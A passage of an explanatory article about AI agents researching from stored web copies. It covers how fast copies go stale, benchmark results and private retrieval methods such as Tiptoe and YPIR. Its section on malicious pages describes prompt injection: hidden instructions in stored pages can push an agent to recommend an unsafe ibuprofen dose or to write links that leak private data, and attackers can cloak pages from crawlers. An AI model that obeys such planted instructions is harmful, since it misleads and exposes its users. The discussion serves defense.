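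Both restrictions seem to have lasted at least into early December, since neither company appears to have announced a return to live access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still lists keeping models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) as its safeguard during research.

### What an agent loses offline

A stored copy of a page may be out of date, and the agent often can't tell. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular URL within a certain time, and its offline search results may not include the date of the copy. It advises against using offline search to prove what a page said at a given moment.

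Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina, who studied crawlers around 2000, used a simple model that shows how quickly copies go stale. Suppose a page changes at random, λ times a day on average, and the crawler copies it every *T* days. The chance that the copy is out of date when an agent reads it at a random time is

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

A stored copy of a page that changes about once a month can be expected to be out of date 37% of the time if the crawler returns monthly, 11% if it returns weekly and just under 2% if it returns daily. If the page changes about once a day and the crawler returns weekly, the figure is 86%. Many changes are trivial, such as a new advertisement, so these figures overstate how often the agent would get a wrong answer. Stored copies probably work well for court judgments, which rarely change, and badly for prices, which change often.

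Crawling more often doesn't help with pages that a site generates only on request. Britain has roughly 2,500 railway stations, so there are about 6.2 million possible journeys from one station to another. To store the fares for each journey on each of the next 84 days, a crawler would need over 500 million pages, and it would have to keep refreshing them as prices changed. This would burden the railway companies much more than agents looking up only the fares their users wanted.

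Official statistics have a similar problem. Many portals assemble a table only after a visitor has chosen the years, regions and categories, so a crawler saves the empty form. The agents that caused trouble at the UN and Medicare portals were looking for figures of this kind. Instead of relying on crawlers, it would be better for the agency to publish the whole dataset as a file, which the store could copy once. Pages behind a login are also missing from the store, so an agent searching offline can't find out when a user's running shoes arrived.

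The effect on research is harder to measure, because almost nobody has tested the same agent on both stored copies and the live web. BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 benchmark by Zijian Chen and colleagues, comes fairly close. It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents built for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of these questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with embedding-based search. OpenAI had reported 54.9% with live browsing on the full BrowseComp set.

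The stored collection had a large advantage because the team made sure it contained the documents needed to answer the questions. A general crawl might lack them. Still, the 14-point gap between the two search methods suggests that an agent's offline results depend heavily on the quality of the index, as well as on which pages the crawler saved.

Scry's *Programmatic internet research* advertises a service that lets agents query a much more general collection of billions of stored documents. Scry reports that an agent using it answered 71.8% of the 900 questions in Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark fully correctly, against 66.1% for Google's Gemini Deep Research agent. Both were graded the same way, but they were different agents, so the gap may be due to the model. Scry was also testing its own product. The result makes it plausible that an agent can do serious research from stored copies,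 but it doesn't show that stored copies are better than the live web.

A store works better for some questions, though, because Scry lets an agent run a program over the whole collection instead of opening pages one at a time, as it would on the live web. The chemist's agent could ask for every page since March that mentions a compound but not a particular patent, which it couldn't reliably find by browsing.

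### Malicious pages in the store

When a crawler saves a page, it also saves any hidden instructions, and an agent may obey them just as it would on the live page. If the agent can't make live requests, the instructions can't get it to send out the user's data through the web tool. They can still corrupt its answer, for instance by getting it to recommend an unsafe dose of ibuprofen. They could also get it to write a link containing private information, and if the user clicked the link, their browser would send that information in a live request.

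Stored copies make some attacks harder. An attacker's server can't respond to what the agent has just done, because the page was saved before the conversation began. The operator can also scan pages for hidden instructions before any agent reads them. But an attacker can still show one version of a page to the crawler and another to everybody else, much as Ayush Paul's site did with Claude. And if a site's owner deletes a malicious comment, the comment stays in the stored copy until the page is copied again.

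### Hiding the query from the store's operator

The store's operator can see every query and every page the agent opens. That might be acceptable if the operator also runs the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because it already has the whole conversation. It is a bigger concern when someone runs the model on their own computer, or gets the model and the store from different companies. The queries alone could then reveal a private fact piece by piece, as the searches about Lee's Market did.

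The simplest solution is to give the user the whole store. *Survival LLM* is a free assistant that runs on the user's own computer, so no operator sees the questions. Its full library takes up 19 GB once installed and, according to Tom's Guide's *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi*, holds roughly 1.5 million articles, including about 930,000 from Wikipedia. The drawback is that both the library and the model have to fit on the computer. In the developer's own test of 22 emergency and first-aid questions, the larger models got between 19 and 21 right, but the one for computers with 16 to 31 GB of memory got only 14.

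Few people could store a large part of the web at home. Private information retrieval lets someone fetch one item from a remote collection without revealing which item it was. The original method, which Benny Chor and colleagues published in 1995, uses two servers with identical copies of the collection. Suppose it has four pages, A, B, C and D, and the agent wants C:

1. The agent's software flips a coin for each page to make a random list, say A and C.
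2. It sends that list to one server. It sends the other server the same list with C switched, so that C comes off if it was on and goes on if it wasn't. Here the other server gets only A.
3. Each server combines the pages on its list with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, in which anything combined with itself cancels out, and returns the result.
4. The software combines the two replies: (A ⊕ C) ⊕ A = C.

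Each server receives a random list, and all 16 possible lists are equally likely whichever page the agent is retrieving. Neither list reveals anything about which page that is unless the servers combine them.

Later methods need only one server. The user's software sends an encrypted number for each page, a 1 for the page it is requesting and a 0 for all the others. With a suitable form of encryption, the server can multiply each page by its number and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the requested page, which only the user's software can read. Each request takes a lot of computation because the server has to process every page. Skipping one would reveal that the agent hadn't asked for it.

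Alexandra Henzinger and colleagues applied these ideas to web search in 2023 with a system called Tiptoe. The user's software turns the query into an embedding and encrypts it. The servers then compare the encrypted embedding with those of 360 million web pages without learning the query. On 45 servers, a search took 2.7 seconds and used as much computing as one processor core does in 145 seconds. The user and the servers exchanged 56.9 MiB of data, about three-quarters of it before the user typed anything.

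That is tolerable for a person who searches a few times a day. An agent running 27 searches about retirement ages would use over an hour of one core's time and transfer about 1.5 GiB. Tiptoe also ranked results less accurately, placing the best match at position 7.7 on average in a standard test, compared with 2.3 for a leading system without privacy protection. It handled general ideas such as "knee pain" better than exact details such as a phone number.

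Researchers have since reduced some of this overhead. Wally, from Hilal Asi and colleagues at Apple, handled 7 to 28 times as many queries per second as Tiptoe on a collection of 3.2 million entries, and sent far less data. It does this by mixing real queries with fake ones and sending them all through an anonymous network, so it needs many simultaneous users and gives a weaker privacy guarantee than Tiptoe's encryption.

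Tiptoe returns addresses, so the agent still has to fetch the pages. Fetching them from the live sites would give up the privacy Tiptoe provided, so the agent would need to retrieve the text privately too. YPIR, a 2024 method by Samir Menon and David Wu, searches a 32 GB collection at about 12 GB per second on each core, with 2.5 MB of communication per request. If that speed held for much larger collections, and assuming 10 kB of text for each of Tiptoe's 360 million pages, fetching one page would take about five minutes on one core. The 108 pages in the retirement-age example would take about nine hours, though many cores could share the work.

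Private retrieval would also stop agents from influencing which pages the crawler fetches. An operator who can't tell which pages agents request can't refresh those pages more often or have the crawler fetch the ones missing from the store.
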